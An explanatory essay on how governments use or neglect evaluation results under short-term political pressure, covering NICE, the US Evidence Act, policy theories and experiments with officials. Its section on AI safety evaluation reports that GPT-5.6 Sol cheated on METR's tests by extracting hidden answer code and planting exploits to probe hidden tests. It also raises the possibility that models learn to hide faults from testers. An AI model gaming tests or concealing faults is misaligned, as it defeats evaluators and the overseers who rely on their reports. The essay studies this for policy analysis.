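# How governments use evaluation results under short-term political pressure

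## How an evaluation is meant to reach a government decision

Governments pay for evaluations to learn whether a training scheme gets people into work, whether a new medicine is worth its price and, since about 2023, whether an AI model could help someone carry out an attack. An evaluation is a structured test of what a programme, treatment or AI system does, with a report that gives the method and the uncertainty. Official definitions are narrower. The US definition, from the Evidence Act of 2018 and now in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, covers assessments of how effective and efficient programmes, policies and organisations are. The UK's Cabinet Office defines evaluation as the systematic assessment of an "intervention", a term that HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central guidance on evaluation, uses for any government activity intended to bring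 about a change. Neither definition clearly covers a private company's AI model, and AI testing has developed under separate arrangements.

An evaluation body is a public or publicly funded centre that carries out or reviews evaluations for government. A safety evaluation tests an AI model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour, or the strength of its safeguards, which are the measures a developer adds to stop the model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully.

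Short-term political pressure means incentives that reward a decision-maker for effects seen within weeks or before the next election. Elections are the most obvious source. Ministers also have to respond to news stories the same day, and a study due in eighteen months can't help them do that. Rivalry with another state can make waiting for a result look like losing, and a stronger partner can make a change of rules part of a trade deal. Firms with money at stake in a decision lobby for it now, while the people who would gain from a better programme in ten years mostly don't know it. None of this is improper in itself, since elected politicians ought to answer to voters, but the pressure usually operates on a shorter timescale than the evaluation.

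### The six steps

An evaluation is meant to go through six steps: (1) someone commissions it, (2) an evaluator runs the test, (3) the evaluator reports the result to government, (4) someone publishes the result, (5) a minister or official makes a decision, and (6) someone checks the effects of that decision. Different people control different steps, and the process can stop at any of them.

Whoever holds the money usually controls step 1. In the UK, the Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, advised on the evidence behind more than 260 business cases in the 2021 and 2025 spending reviews. It also attached spending conditions so that priority projects would include an evaluation. According to its new strategy (Evaluation Task Force, 2026), the share of major government projects with a good evaluation plan rose from 8% in 2019 to a little over 34% in 2025,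 and the unit claims some of the credit. About two thirds of these projects still lack a good plan, which leaves little evidence for the later steps. Questions that nobody asks are also the easiest to ignore, because there are no findings on them.

At step 2 the evaluator controls the method but seldom the budget, the data or, in AI evaluations, the system being tested. A funder can end the work partway through. In 2025 the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, cut roughly 85% of its contracts. A commentary in Government Executive (2026) argues that most of the evaluation capacity was lost almost immediately because the government had relied on outside contracts rather than permanent staff and data systems. The institute has since begun to rehire.

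Step 3 is the hardest to see from outside. The officials who asked for the finding receive it and decide how senior an audience it reaches and what covering note goes with it. The Evaluation Task Force now writes of a "translation gap" between the evidence that departments produce and the evidence that shapes decisions. Evaluators cause some of this gap. *Government and academia* (2026), a study by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, found that some evidence centres avoid clear recommendations and give only their account of what the evidence shows. This caution protects their standing with both sides, but it leaves officials, who have less time and know the study less well, to turn the finding into an option.

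Departments normally control publication (step 4). The UK protocol for government social research gives them 12 weeks to publish. According to Parallel Parliament's *Government*, a parliamentary record that quotes the protocol, a department that misses the date should notify its head of profession and record the reason. That reason can be an election period or an approaching budget, so the rule allows for the political calendar. Agencies and other arm's-length bodies need not follow the protocol, although Government Social Research (2015) encourages them to. A finding published after a vote cannot affect it, and the older record suggests that delay matters more than outright suppression. Times Higher Education's *Publish research promptly, not when it suits you, ministers told* (2016) covered an inquiry by Sir Stephen Sedley, a former appeal judge, who found "no recent evidence" that ministers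 had buried inconvenient studies for good but many examples of politically convenient delay. Sedley was a trustee of Sense about Science, the campaign group that commissioned him.

At step 5 the decision-maker may base the decision on the finding (instrumental use), gradually come to see the problem differently because of it (conceptual use) or cite it to support a position already taken (political use). In most systems she may also do nothing. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's Next for Federal Evidence-Based Policymaking* describes a US programme that shows no sign of meaningful change since its evaluation was published, and the law did not require anyone to explain why.

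Auditors carry out step 6, if anyone does. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, has reviewed 23 agencies' assessments of their own capacity to build and use evidence. The Evidence Act calls for that review, which did not examine whether particular findings changed particular programmes. Checking is easier when the decision was specific. For example, NICE, which appraises medicines for the health service in England, advises local health managers on how to show that a treatment it has recommended is available to patients.

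### How strongly a result binds

Countries differ most at step 5, and NICE (the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence) is at the strong end. Its technology appraisals compare a new treatment with current care using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in perfect health, or an equivalent mix of longer life and better health. NICE divides the treatment's extra cost by the QALYs it adds and compares the result with a threshold range. NICE explains that this range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for years, with a much higher figure for ultra-rare conditions.

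Under *The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Constitution and Functions)* (2013), the regulations that govern NICE, the relevant health bodies "must comply" with a positive recommendation, normally within three months, and must set aside whatever part of their budgets the treatment requires. The health secretary chooses which technologies NICE appraises but, under the regulations as first made, could not direct NICE on the substance of a recommendation. Ministers therefore controlled step 1, NICE controlled steps 2 to 4, and step 5 followed more or less automatically. If NICE rejects a treatment, ministers can still find the money elsewhere, as they did with the Cancer Drugs Fund.

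NICE must allow more than three months for a positive result to take effect if the health service first needs training, infrastructure, staff or other resources, or if the treatment is not yet on sale in England. NICE's *Funding Variation Process Update* (2026) lists four such delays in the 25 years of the mandate. The first and shortest, in 2015, was two months for the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir. In 2023 NICE agreed to five years for hybrid closed loops, which are automated insulin systems for people with type 1 diabetes. In 2024 it agreed to a year for the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid and twelve years for the weight-loss drug tirzepatide.

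Four is very few for NICE, which handles around 70 medicines a year and recommends 91% of those it evaluates, according to Healthcare Management's *Government confirms changes to NICE's cost-effectiveness thresholds*. But three of the four date from 2023 or later, and twelve years is longer than two full parliaments. NHS England, which runs the health service, may ask for more time when a treatment would cost over £40 million in any of its first three years. The regulations do not list cost itself as a ground for delay, so in practice NHS England asks because of the cost but justifies the delay legally by the health service's lack of readiness. NICE itself writes of the "broader political nature of the mechanism".

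In March 2026 ministers also gained some control over the threshold. By April NICE was using a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. *Medical Treatments*, a written answer to Parliament by the health minister Zubir Ahmed (2026), describes this range as in line with commitments in the US-UK Economic Prosperity Deal of December 2025. A medicine that costs £16,000 more than current care and adds half a QALY, for example, costs £32,000 per QALY, which is above the old range but within the new one. The likely decision therefore changes from no to yes, although the trial data and appraisal method are the same. The expected effect is modest, since Healthcare Management cites an estimate of three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year.

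The government justifies the new power by arguing that the threshold expresses how much of the health budget should go to new treatments, and that elected politicians should decide this. Slides for NICE's board, *Changes to cost effectiveness threshold* (2025), present the change as clarifying that ministers are responsible for the medicines budget and NICE for the method. The argument has considerable merit, since no clinical trial can determine what a country should pay for a year of life. But the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports that 40% of the written comments on the first proposal raised concerns about political interference, and that 76% of the 203 respondents opposed the plan to free NICE from consulting on changes that follow from a ministerial direction. Business respondents leaned the other way, and 62% of them disagreed with limiting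 the power to the threshold. The department went ahead without material changes. Ministers still cannot dictate an appraisal, but they can now move the threshold that separates a positive result from a negative one, and a trade partner or an industry can press them to do so.

Membership of the What Works Network, a UK group of evidence centres founded in 2013, carries no such legal force. The government page *What Works Network* lists nine centres, three affiliates and one programme, in fields from policing to homelessness that account for more than £250 billion of public spending. The centres gather existing studies, commission new trials where evidence is missing and put the findings into a form that a head teacher or a police chief can use. Apart from NICE, which is also a member, they rely on persuasion at step 5.

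They also have to keep their funders. The Institute for Government describes a "balancing act" in which government money gives ministers some leverage over bodies that are useful because they are independent. What Works Wellbeing helped to change the Treasury's guidance on appraising policies, but it had no lasting ministerial sponsor and no department that would take responsibility for its subject. It closed in 2024 when the money ran out. The Welsh centre dealt with the risk at step 4 by formally committing to publish the findings of its work for the Welsh Government, however they reflect on policy, though the government can still ignore them.

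In the United States, the Evidence Act, signed in January 2019, places its evaluation duties on 24 large federal agencies, according to the government's *Evidence Plans* page. Each agency must name an Evaluation Officer, whom its head must choose for expertise and without regard to political affiliation. It must also write a learning agenda, which lists the policy questions it wants to answer and the data and methods it might use, and a yearly evaluation plan for the studies it is about to start. These sections of the U.S. Code do not require an agency to change a programme, or even to reply, when a result comes in. Congress also provided little money and directed agency heads to use existing procedures and employees as far as practicable.

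The White House budget office, OMB, sets the detailed rules, and its current ones tighten step 1 considerably. Agencies used to publish a learning agenda every four years and a separate evaluation plan. According to the Data Foundation, a Washington non-profit, a single yearly evidence plan replaces both from the 2027 budget cycle. Under OMB's *Section 290—Evaluation and Evidence-Building Activities* (2025), the plan contains three to five priority questions, each of which must serve a priority of the administration or the agency head. OMB must approve the questions and then clear the plan before publication. The agency also has to state how it will use the evidence, which partly addresses step 5. Every activity must finish within 12 months. An agency may study a larger question one part at a time, which leaves some room for long studies, but the format does not suit a question such as whether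 a preschool programme raises earnings at age 25. The time limit could be defended as a cure for studies that arrive too late to be used, and OMB's own standards ask for results "when they are needed", but it also brings the government's research schedule close to its political one.

### What an AI safety evaluation reports

Three public bodies conduct or oversee evaluations in the jurisdictions with the most developed arrangements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is a research organisation inside the science ministry that tests leading models before and after release. It reports funding of £66 million a year. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, known as CAISSI since autumn 2026) succeeded the US AI Safety Institute and tests models for the federal government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises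 the makers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

An evaluation score means little without an account of how the tester got it. A drug appraisal rests on trials of a fixed molecule, but developers go on changing an AI model up to release and after it, so the reader needs to know which version the evaluator tested. The reader also needs to know what access the evaluator had. A tester who can only send questions and read answers learns less than one who also sees the model's chain of thought, the running text in which it works through a problem. Before release, evaluators can test a model only if the developer gives them access to it, which is called pre-deployment access. A test with safeguards on shows roughly what an ordinary user could get out of the model, while a test with safeguards off shows what someone who had broken through them could get. A low score may only mean that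 the evaluator put little effort into elicitation, the work of drawing out a capability with good prompts, tools and repeated attempts. The report should also give a range as well as a number.

A report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates all of these. METR (2026), a non-profit research group that tests AI models, published it on 26 June 2026. OpenAI had given METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (the name suggests that its guardrails were removed), the raw chain of thought and written answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR ran its standard suite, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes as more than 100 coding tasks that take a person between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the pattern of successes to calculate the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half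 the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this figure does not measure how long the model can run without a break.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR then had to decide how to count such attempts, and the estimate depended almost entirely on that decision.

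| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (discarded) | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

Discarding the attempts affected the estimate because it left no data for several of the long tasks that do the most to determine it. This is why the upper bound is absurdly high, at more than five years of full-time work. For comparison, METR had put OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, within a range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR does not consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement.

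An official who wanted to approve the model could quote 11 hours, which Transformer puts roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. One who wanted to hold it back could quote 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, from the same test. The press mostly wrote about the cheating rather than the choice of number, and not always carefully. According to The Decoder's headline, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tests more than every earlier model. METR claimed only that the model had the highest detected rate of cheating among the public models it had evaluated with one particular agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. METR also thinks that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

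METR judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. This is the conclusion a government would most want, and METR based it largely on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, rather than on the time horizon. The conclusion may well be right, but someone who reads only the conclusion or only the time horizon will not see the reasoning or how much it depends on the developer's numbers.

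METR found the visible cheating, and the incidents that OpenAI disclosed, somewhat reassuring because they suggest that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If a later model showed far fewer such faults, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide them. An ordinary test before release cannot show whether the model has improved or is hiding its faults. This reasoning is hard to fit into a ministerial briefing, and a minister under pressure to show progress would naturally report the drop as an improvement.

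OpenAI also had a role in step 4. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before it was published. METR says both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential material, and that it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that was based on non-public information, so METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

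## Theories of why governments use or ignore evidence

Officials often receive a sound evaluation and decide without it. Whether they ignored it depends on what counts as using it. After years of work with the US government, Weiss (1979) distinguished seven meanings of research use in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. In the two instrumental meanings, a discovery suggests a new policy, or officials with a defined problem look for a study that solves it. In the two political meanings, decision-makers cite a study to support a position they already hold, or point to a study still under way as a reason to delay. The other three fit only roughly under conceptual use. Ideas from many studies gradually influence how officials think, researchers join a wider conversation with lobbyists and colleagues, or research and policy both follow the intellectual fashions of the day.

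Weiss expected direct use of research to be uncommon. Conaway quotes her earlier claim that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". If she is right, it should be hard to find decisions that a single report changed, and much easier to find officials who ask different questions than they did ten years ago. This theory is difficult to disprove, because an evaluator whose study changed nothing can always claim that it shifted the debate. Gradual influence also suits some findings better than others. A general result, such as that determined users can often get round a model's safeguards, may stay useful for years, but a score for one version of one model probably won't.

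### Waiting for the window

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, wanted to know why an idea that has been around for years suddenly becomes policy. Mucciaroni reports in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process* that Kingdon interviewed more than 240 people involved in federal policy, mostly in health and transport, for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). The garbage can model is an earlier account of how universities and other complex organisations make decisions. It holds that problems, solutions and choices arise more or less independently, and that a decision depends on which of them happen to be present at the same time.

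Kingdon adapted this into three "streams", described in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016). In the problem stream, attention suddenly shifts to an issue, perhaps after a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists slowly work up solutions and get colleagues used to them, which Kingdon called softening up. The politics stream concerns whether those in power have the motive and opportunity to act, which often changes with a new government. Policy changes significantly only when all three come together during a brief window. Policy entrepreneurs, as Kingdon called them, prepare solutions and wait for a problem to attach them to.

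An evaluation can draw attention to a problem or show that a solution works, but in Kingdon's account its effect depends heavily on timing. Most windows for policy change close before anyone can exploit them, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress, and attention often moves on before officials could work out options from scratch. A rough answer that already exists when a scandal breaks will therefore tend to have more influence than a careful study commissioned in response. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) draws on the same literature to offer policymakers strategies that depend on the state of the problem, the policy and the politics.

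Kingdon's framework is easy to apply after the event, which is both an attraction and a weakness. Cairney and Jones complain that a researcher can read one book, or a couple of chapters, and produce a publishable case study without testing any hypothesis. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cite this body of work, but only 334 that said in the abstract that they applied it. They concede that applications often fail to define and measure the main concepts consistently, but describe a network of scholars who now work from shared hypotheses. The policy scholars' association IPPA notes that researchers have applied the framework to every stage of the policy process except evaluation, which makes it harder to use here.

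Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy usually changes little for long periods and then changes abruptly. They argue that in some cases, gradually getting policymakers used to an idea hardly matters, because the issue moves to a part of government less committed to the existing policy. An evaluation body that has spent years building trust with one department could then find that another office has made the decision.

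### Research as a source of authority

Kingdon's theory suggests that officials would use a good finding if it reached them at the right moment. Boswell (2008) is less hopeful, arguing in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* that public bodies value research for the authority it gives them as well as for its content. A body that visibly consults experts looks competent, which helps it defend its budget and remit. Boswell calls this the legitimising function. She also describes a substantiating function, closer to what Weiss meant by ammunition, in which research lends weight to a preference the body already has.

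Which function dominates depends partly on how others judge the organisation. An organisation judged by its results has a reason to use research to improve them. The appearance of expertise may be enough for one judged by what it says and decides, as Boswell thinks the European Commission's justice and home affairs directorate is. Substantiating use also requires that people disagree about the policy and accept evidence as a proper way to settle the disagreement, so citing a study gains little when everyone expects a vote to settle it.

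Boswell turns this into signs that an outsider could look for:

| | Instrumental | Legitimising | Substantiating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research topics | Follow the body's performance targets | Fit its policy goals only loosely | Follow the lines of political dispute |
| Decision-makers' interest | Intensive, and they take up the findings | Weak | Strong in topics and helpful findings, weak in method |
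| Publicity | No particular interest | Wide, to show that the body uses research | Selective, for findings that help |

She looked for these signs in the European Migration Network, which the Commission's justice and home affairs directorate set up in 2002 to supply research for better immigration policy. She interviewed nine officials, collected questionnaires from ten and sat in on three meetings. Few staff outside the team that ran the network knew its studies. One study, on how countries receive asylum seekers, came out in May 2006, when the relevant directive was already in force. The Commission paid for what an official called "nice shiny looking brochures", and senior officials hoped the research would help win over reluctant national governments. Later topics fitted the legislative calendar better, so the instrumental purpose was at least partly real.

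Boswell acknowledges that she chose a case that favoured her theory, a directorate in a contested field and far removed from the effects of its own policies. The network is evidence that symbolic use happens, but not of how common it is. She expects national governments to care more about the content of knowledge where the public can see what a policy does. Even so, the article's abstract says organisations are "just as likely" to value knowledge for its symbolic uses as for its practical ones, and a blurb for her later book, *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2009), repeats the phrase about policymakers. Work on immigration alone can't really support that claim about frequency. The narrower finding that symbolic use happens is still useful. A government may fund an evaluation body well and praise it in speeches while taking little interest in its findings, so neither the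 body's budget nor its publicity is good evidence of its influence.

### What voters reward

Elected politicians may also neglect a finding because acting on it might win them no votes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether the US president's party did better in a county when the federal government had spent more there on disaster relief or preparedness. They combined county election results with federal spending records and estimates of storm, flood and earthquake damage for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning, and totalled each over the three years before an election. Their statistical model in effect compared each county with itself at other elections, after removing national swings.

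An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect.

Yet preparedness was a much better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra dollar spent on it prevented about $7.37 of damage within a single four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total after allowing for interest and the ageing of the defences. The single-cycle estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of very roughly $1.60 to $13, but even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. The figure is also an average, so the next project might prevent less damage.

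Federal spending matched the voting pattern. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. In the three years before the 1988 election it spent 28 cents on preparedness for each dollar of relief. By 2004 this had fallen to 5 cents, even counting new fire service grants aimed mostly at terrorism. Votes may not fully explain this, since officials at the federal emergency agency told the researchers that public criticism after earlier disasters had focused on failures to help victims.

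The word "myopic" in Healy and Malhotra's title is slightly misleading. Voters rewarded spending in the final year before an election about as much as spending over all three years, and they did not reward preparedness projects even when these began and ended within one presidential term. Who received the money mattered more than when it was spent. Direct payments to individuals won votes, while collective relief such as clearing debris did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would have rewarded it in that form. Healy and Malhotra also suggest that voters don't reward preparedness because they cannot observe the damage a flood wall prevented, although the study did not test this directly. This seems to me the most likely reason to expect the same pattern in AI safety, where a government that delays a dangerous model must explain the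 delay and seek credit for preventing an accident that nobody saw.

Voters who ignore preparedness may still be rational, since people can hardly reward what they can't see. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) contributes theory on how to tell irrational voting from sensible voting based on poor information.

Attention can change the incentive for a while. In January 2005 experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", and large-scale action followed only after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of Californian voters approved a bond measure with $4.1 billion for flood control, including many in places that the work would not protect. Kingdon's theory fits this well: the warning and the remedy both existed, and a disaster elsewhere opened the window. It did not stay open long. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put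 repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. (The two questions differ, which exaggerates the fall.)

Healy and Malhotra also found tentative evidence that governments can make prevention visible to voters. In the late 1990s the federal programme Project Impact gave 57 communities grants for disaster preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democratic vote held up 1.9% better in those counties than elsewhere. However, the government had chosen the communities, so the researchers could not rule out that other differences explained the result.

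### When a test is worth nothing to the person who decides

Such incentives can make a good test useless. Suppose a minister must decide whether to allow the release of an AI model that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A safety evaluation catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm. Delaying the release prevents that harm but causes a loss of 20 units, whether or not the model is dangerous.

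Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test flags 80 of the dangerous ones and 90 of the safe ones, so a flagged model has a 47% chance of being dangerous (80 out of 170). Of the 830 models that pass, 20 (2.4%) are dangerous.

The minister should delay when the probability of danger is above her decision threshold of 20% (20 ÷ 100), because the expected harm then exceeds the loss from delay. Without a test, she releases the model because the probability is only 10%, and the expected loss is 10 units. With the test, she delays flagged models, for an expected loss of 3.4 units (17% of 20), and releases the rest, for an expected loss of 2 units (2% of 100). The total is 5.4 units, so the test reduces the public's expected loss by 4.6 units.

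Now suppose the harm would come after the election and the minister gives it a weight of 0.4. She counts 100 units of harm as 40 but still counts the delay as a loss of 20, so her threshold rises to 20 ÷ 40, or 50%.

| Test result | How often | Chance that the model is dangerous | Decision at full weight (threshold 20%) | Decision at weight 0.4 (threshold 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 17% | 47% | Delay | Release |
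| Passed | 83% | 2.4% | Release | Release |

She releases the model whatever the test shows, so the test is worth nothing to her and the public's expected loss goes back up to 10. This can happen even if she trusts the evaluators and understands the result. In this calculation, she also revises her beliefs perfectly, and whether officials do so is a question for experiments.

The result is sensitive to the numbers. If she gives later harm a weight of *w*, following the test is worth 8*w* − 3.4 to her, which is the 8 units of expected harm it prevents, multiplied by *w*, minus the 3.4 units of expected delay. This is zero when *w* is 0.425, so at 0.4 she only just ignores the test. She would follow a test that wrongly flagged 5% of safe models instead of 10%, because a flagged model would then have a 64% chance of being dangerous, which is above even her higher threshold. Evaluators who face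 short-sighted politicians therefore have a practical reason to reduce false alarms.

A minister who isn't short-sighted could make the same decision. If she gives later harm its full weight but believes that delay would do 50 units of harm, perhaps because a rival state would pull ahead, her threshold is again 50%. It is therefore hard to prove short-term pressure from the mere fact that a minister ignored a positive result. A short-sighted minister can also cite the harm of delay as a respectable reason for her decision.

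### How to read silence

A minister who will release the model regardless of the result may still want the test, because she can announce a pass and keep quiet about a failure. The model has an 83% chance of passing. Boswell's substantiating function predicts this selective publicity.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 why withholding a bad result ought not to work. If sellers can prove their product's quality grade, from 1 to 5, at no cost, a seller with a 5 will show it. Buyers then infer that a silent seller has a 4 at best, and they offer a price based on the average of the lower grades. That is less than a 4 is worth, so a seller with a 4 shows hers too. The same reasoning applies to 3 and then 2, until only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain from disclosure and buyers treat silence as a 1. Similarly, voters who know a test took place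 should read the minister's silence as a failed test and put the danger at 47%.

The inference depends on several conditions. The audience must know that a result exists, publishing it must take little money or effort, and there must be no other plausible reason for secrecy. Government testing often fails to meet the last condition. Suppose that half of all passes would stay unpublished anyway because of commercial confidentiality or national security. Out of 1,000 tests, the public then hears nothing about 170 flagged models and 415 that passed. Of these 585 models, 90 are dangerous, so silence implies only a 15% chance that a model is dangerous. Voters with the full 20% threshold would no longer object to its release. In this example, they would stop objecting once confidentiality or security kept about a third of passes unpublished.

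If a government publishes nothing under a blanket rule of secrecy, as with the halt on CAISI's public reports, its silence about a particular model is not evidence about that model, and the estimate stays at 10%. The timing of the rule may still be informative if officials adopted it after seeing the results. A general duty to publish makes silence more informative because it removes innocent explanations. The UK's 12-week rule for government research does this only partly, since a department can cite an election period as the reason for a delay.

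Officials can also mislead by publishing selectively, for instance by reporting one flattering figure from METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and omitting the others. Readers can discount that figure only if they know the others exist.

### What evidence cannot settle

Several scholars argue that deciding against the evidence is often proper, whereas the theories above treat it as something to explain. Daniel Sarewitz argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that many disputes that look scientific are conflicts of values, and that more research gives each side more to cite while the argument about values never takes place. Justin Parkhurst, in *The Politics of Evidence* (2017), worried that a demand for evidence can steer debate towards what researchers can measure. Paul Cairney, who co-wrote the critique of Kingdon's followers, has argued in his work on evidence-based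 policymaking that politicians must weigh findings against beliefs, public opinion and other demands, and that scientists are naive to expect otherwise.

Officials reach similar conclusions from experience. The Commission had first wanted independent researchers to run its migration network, and one senior official told Boswell that the hope of an objective view of migration had been naive. He expected one side or the other to exploit the network politically, whatever it did. Boswell's *Can debates on immigration be 'evidence-based'?* asks whether political debate can and should rest on evidence, and observes that people began to expect this only quite recently.

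The worked example supports much of this objection. The test supplies the 80% and the 10%, and perhaps helps with the initial estimate. It can't determine how bad the harm would be compared with a delay, or how much weight to give the present relative to the future. Those judgements set the threshold, and voters can remove a minister, but not an evaluator, for making them badly. NICE's cost threshold raised the same issue.

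The usual reply is that ministers may overrule a finding but should not hide or misstate it. A minister who says that a model has a 47% chance of being dangerous, and that she will allow it because delay would be worse, has made a judgement that her opponents can attack. If she says instead that the tests found nothing serious, voters can't judge her values because they don't know what risk she accepted. Weiss similarly saw nothing improper in using research as ammunition, so long as nobody distorted it.

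I find no convincing democratic answer to this, because an objection based on voters' right to choose can hardly justify keeping them ignorant.

 

The practical difficulties of requiring governments to publish test results are more serious. Some findings contain details that would help an attacker, although a government can normally publish the conclusion without the method. A duty to publish may also discourage testing. The minister who plans to release the model regardless of the result faces a 17% chance of an embarrassing report, which she can avoid by not commissioning the test. Developers who voluntarily grant pre-deployment access can likewise withhold it to avoid such a report. Compulsory publication therefore works best when testing is also compulsory.

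The boundary between a finding and a value judgement is also not always clear. An evaluator who makes a test more sensitive will catch more dangerous models but also delay more safe ones. How sensitive to make it depends on how harmful each error is relative to the other, which is again a question for the minister. Agreeing on thresholds in advance would help with part of this problem, because a minister who has to choose between 20% and 50% before the result arrives can't adjust her values to fit it.

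## Experiments on how officials and politicians respond to evidence

The minister in the worked example read her test result correctly and ignored it only because her threshold was too high. Real officials may also misread a result, or never ask for it. Researchers have tested this by randomly choosing which officials receive a piece of evidence, or which version of it, and comparing what they then believe or do. The random choice matters because officials who seek out research are probably more open to it than those who don't.

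Some of these studies follow officials in their jobs for months. Others are half-hour exercises, in a survey or at a workshop, in which officials look at numbers and make a judgement.

### What politicians do with a new number

Brazil's directly elected mayors control preschools, preventive health care and some local taxes. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with these mayors and other municipal officials. For the first, they recruited 764 officials, about half of them mayors, at conferences in 2017 and 2018. Each official guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The average guess was 0.42 standard deviations, roughly twice the gain associated with an extra year of high school in Brazil.

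Each official then received 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could bid some of them for the result of a real trial. A random draw set the price. Anyone who bid at least that much paid the drawn price, not their bid, so nobody gained by bidding low. The price was usually zero, so 80–90% of the officials saw a result whatever they bid. This let the researchers observe how beliefs changed both among officials who wanted the result and among those who were indifferent to it.

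The average bid was 45 tickets, worth about $36 by the researchers' estimate, and 99% of the officials bid something. This suggests the officials were curious, though they were bidding prize tickets rather than municipal money, and a researcher was in the room.

After seeing a result, officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it on average. A mayor who expected an effect of 0.4 and read about a trial that found 0.1 would typically end up near 0.3. Some 43% of officials moved part of the way, 28% did not move at all, 13% overshot and 15% moved in the wrong direction. These shares are rough because the tablet recorded beliefs only in steps of 0.1, so a mayor who moved from 0.46 to 0.54 would be recorded as not moving.

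### Neglect of uncertainty

How far an official ought to move depends on how reliable the new result is compared with what she already knew. A simple statistical model, which Hjort and colleagues use as a benchmark, makes the new belief a weighted average:

new belief = (1 − π) × old belief + π × study result

The weight π equals the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the study's variance. (Variance is the square of the standard error, so it is large when a figure is uncertain.)

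Suppose an official expects an effect of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2 (a variance of 0.04). A large trial finds 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1 (a variance of 0.01). The weight on the trial is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8, so she should now expect an effect of 0.16. If a small trial finds the same 0.1 with a standard error of 0.4, its weight falls to 0.2 and she should still expect 0.34. An official who neglects uncertainty changes her estimate by about the same amount in both cases.

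The Brazilian officials came fairly close to this mistake. Under the model, the ratio π ÷ (1 − π) should grow in proportion to the number of participants in the trial. A trial in Colombia had 1,420 participants and one in Jamaica had 130, so the ratio should have been 10.9 times higher for Colombia, but it was only 1.8 times higher. For a trial across the United States with 4,667 participants and one in Michigan with 123, it should have been 37.9 times higher but was only 5.4 times higher. The officials took sample size into account, but too little. Hjort and colleagues can't tell whether they trusted the small trials too much or the large ones too little, and the calculation assumes that sample size alone determines a trial's precision. The officials also bid only about 9% more for the large trials.

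Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found much the same when they described a hypothetical study to people at a World Bank workshop on impact evaluation. According to Hjort and colleagues, who compare the two experiments, these policymakers reacted too little to the width of a confidence interval. They were no less willing to learn than the Brazilians, and put a median weight of 0.5 on the new study. An official who reacted this way would treat METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol as a firm measurement and overlook the very wide interval around it.

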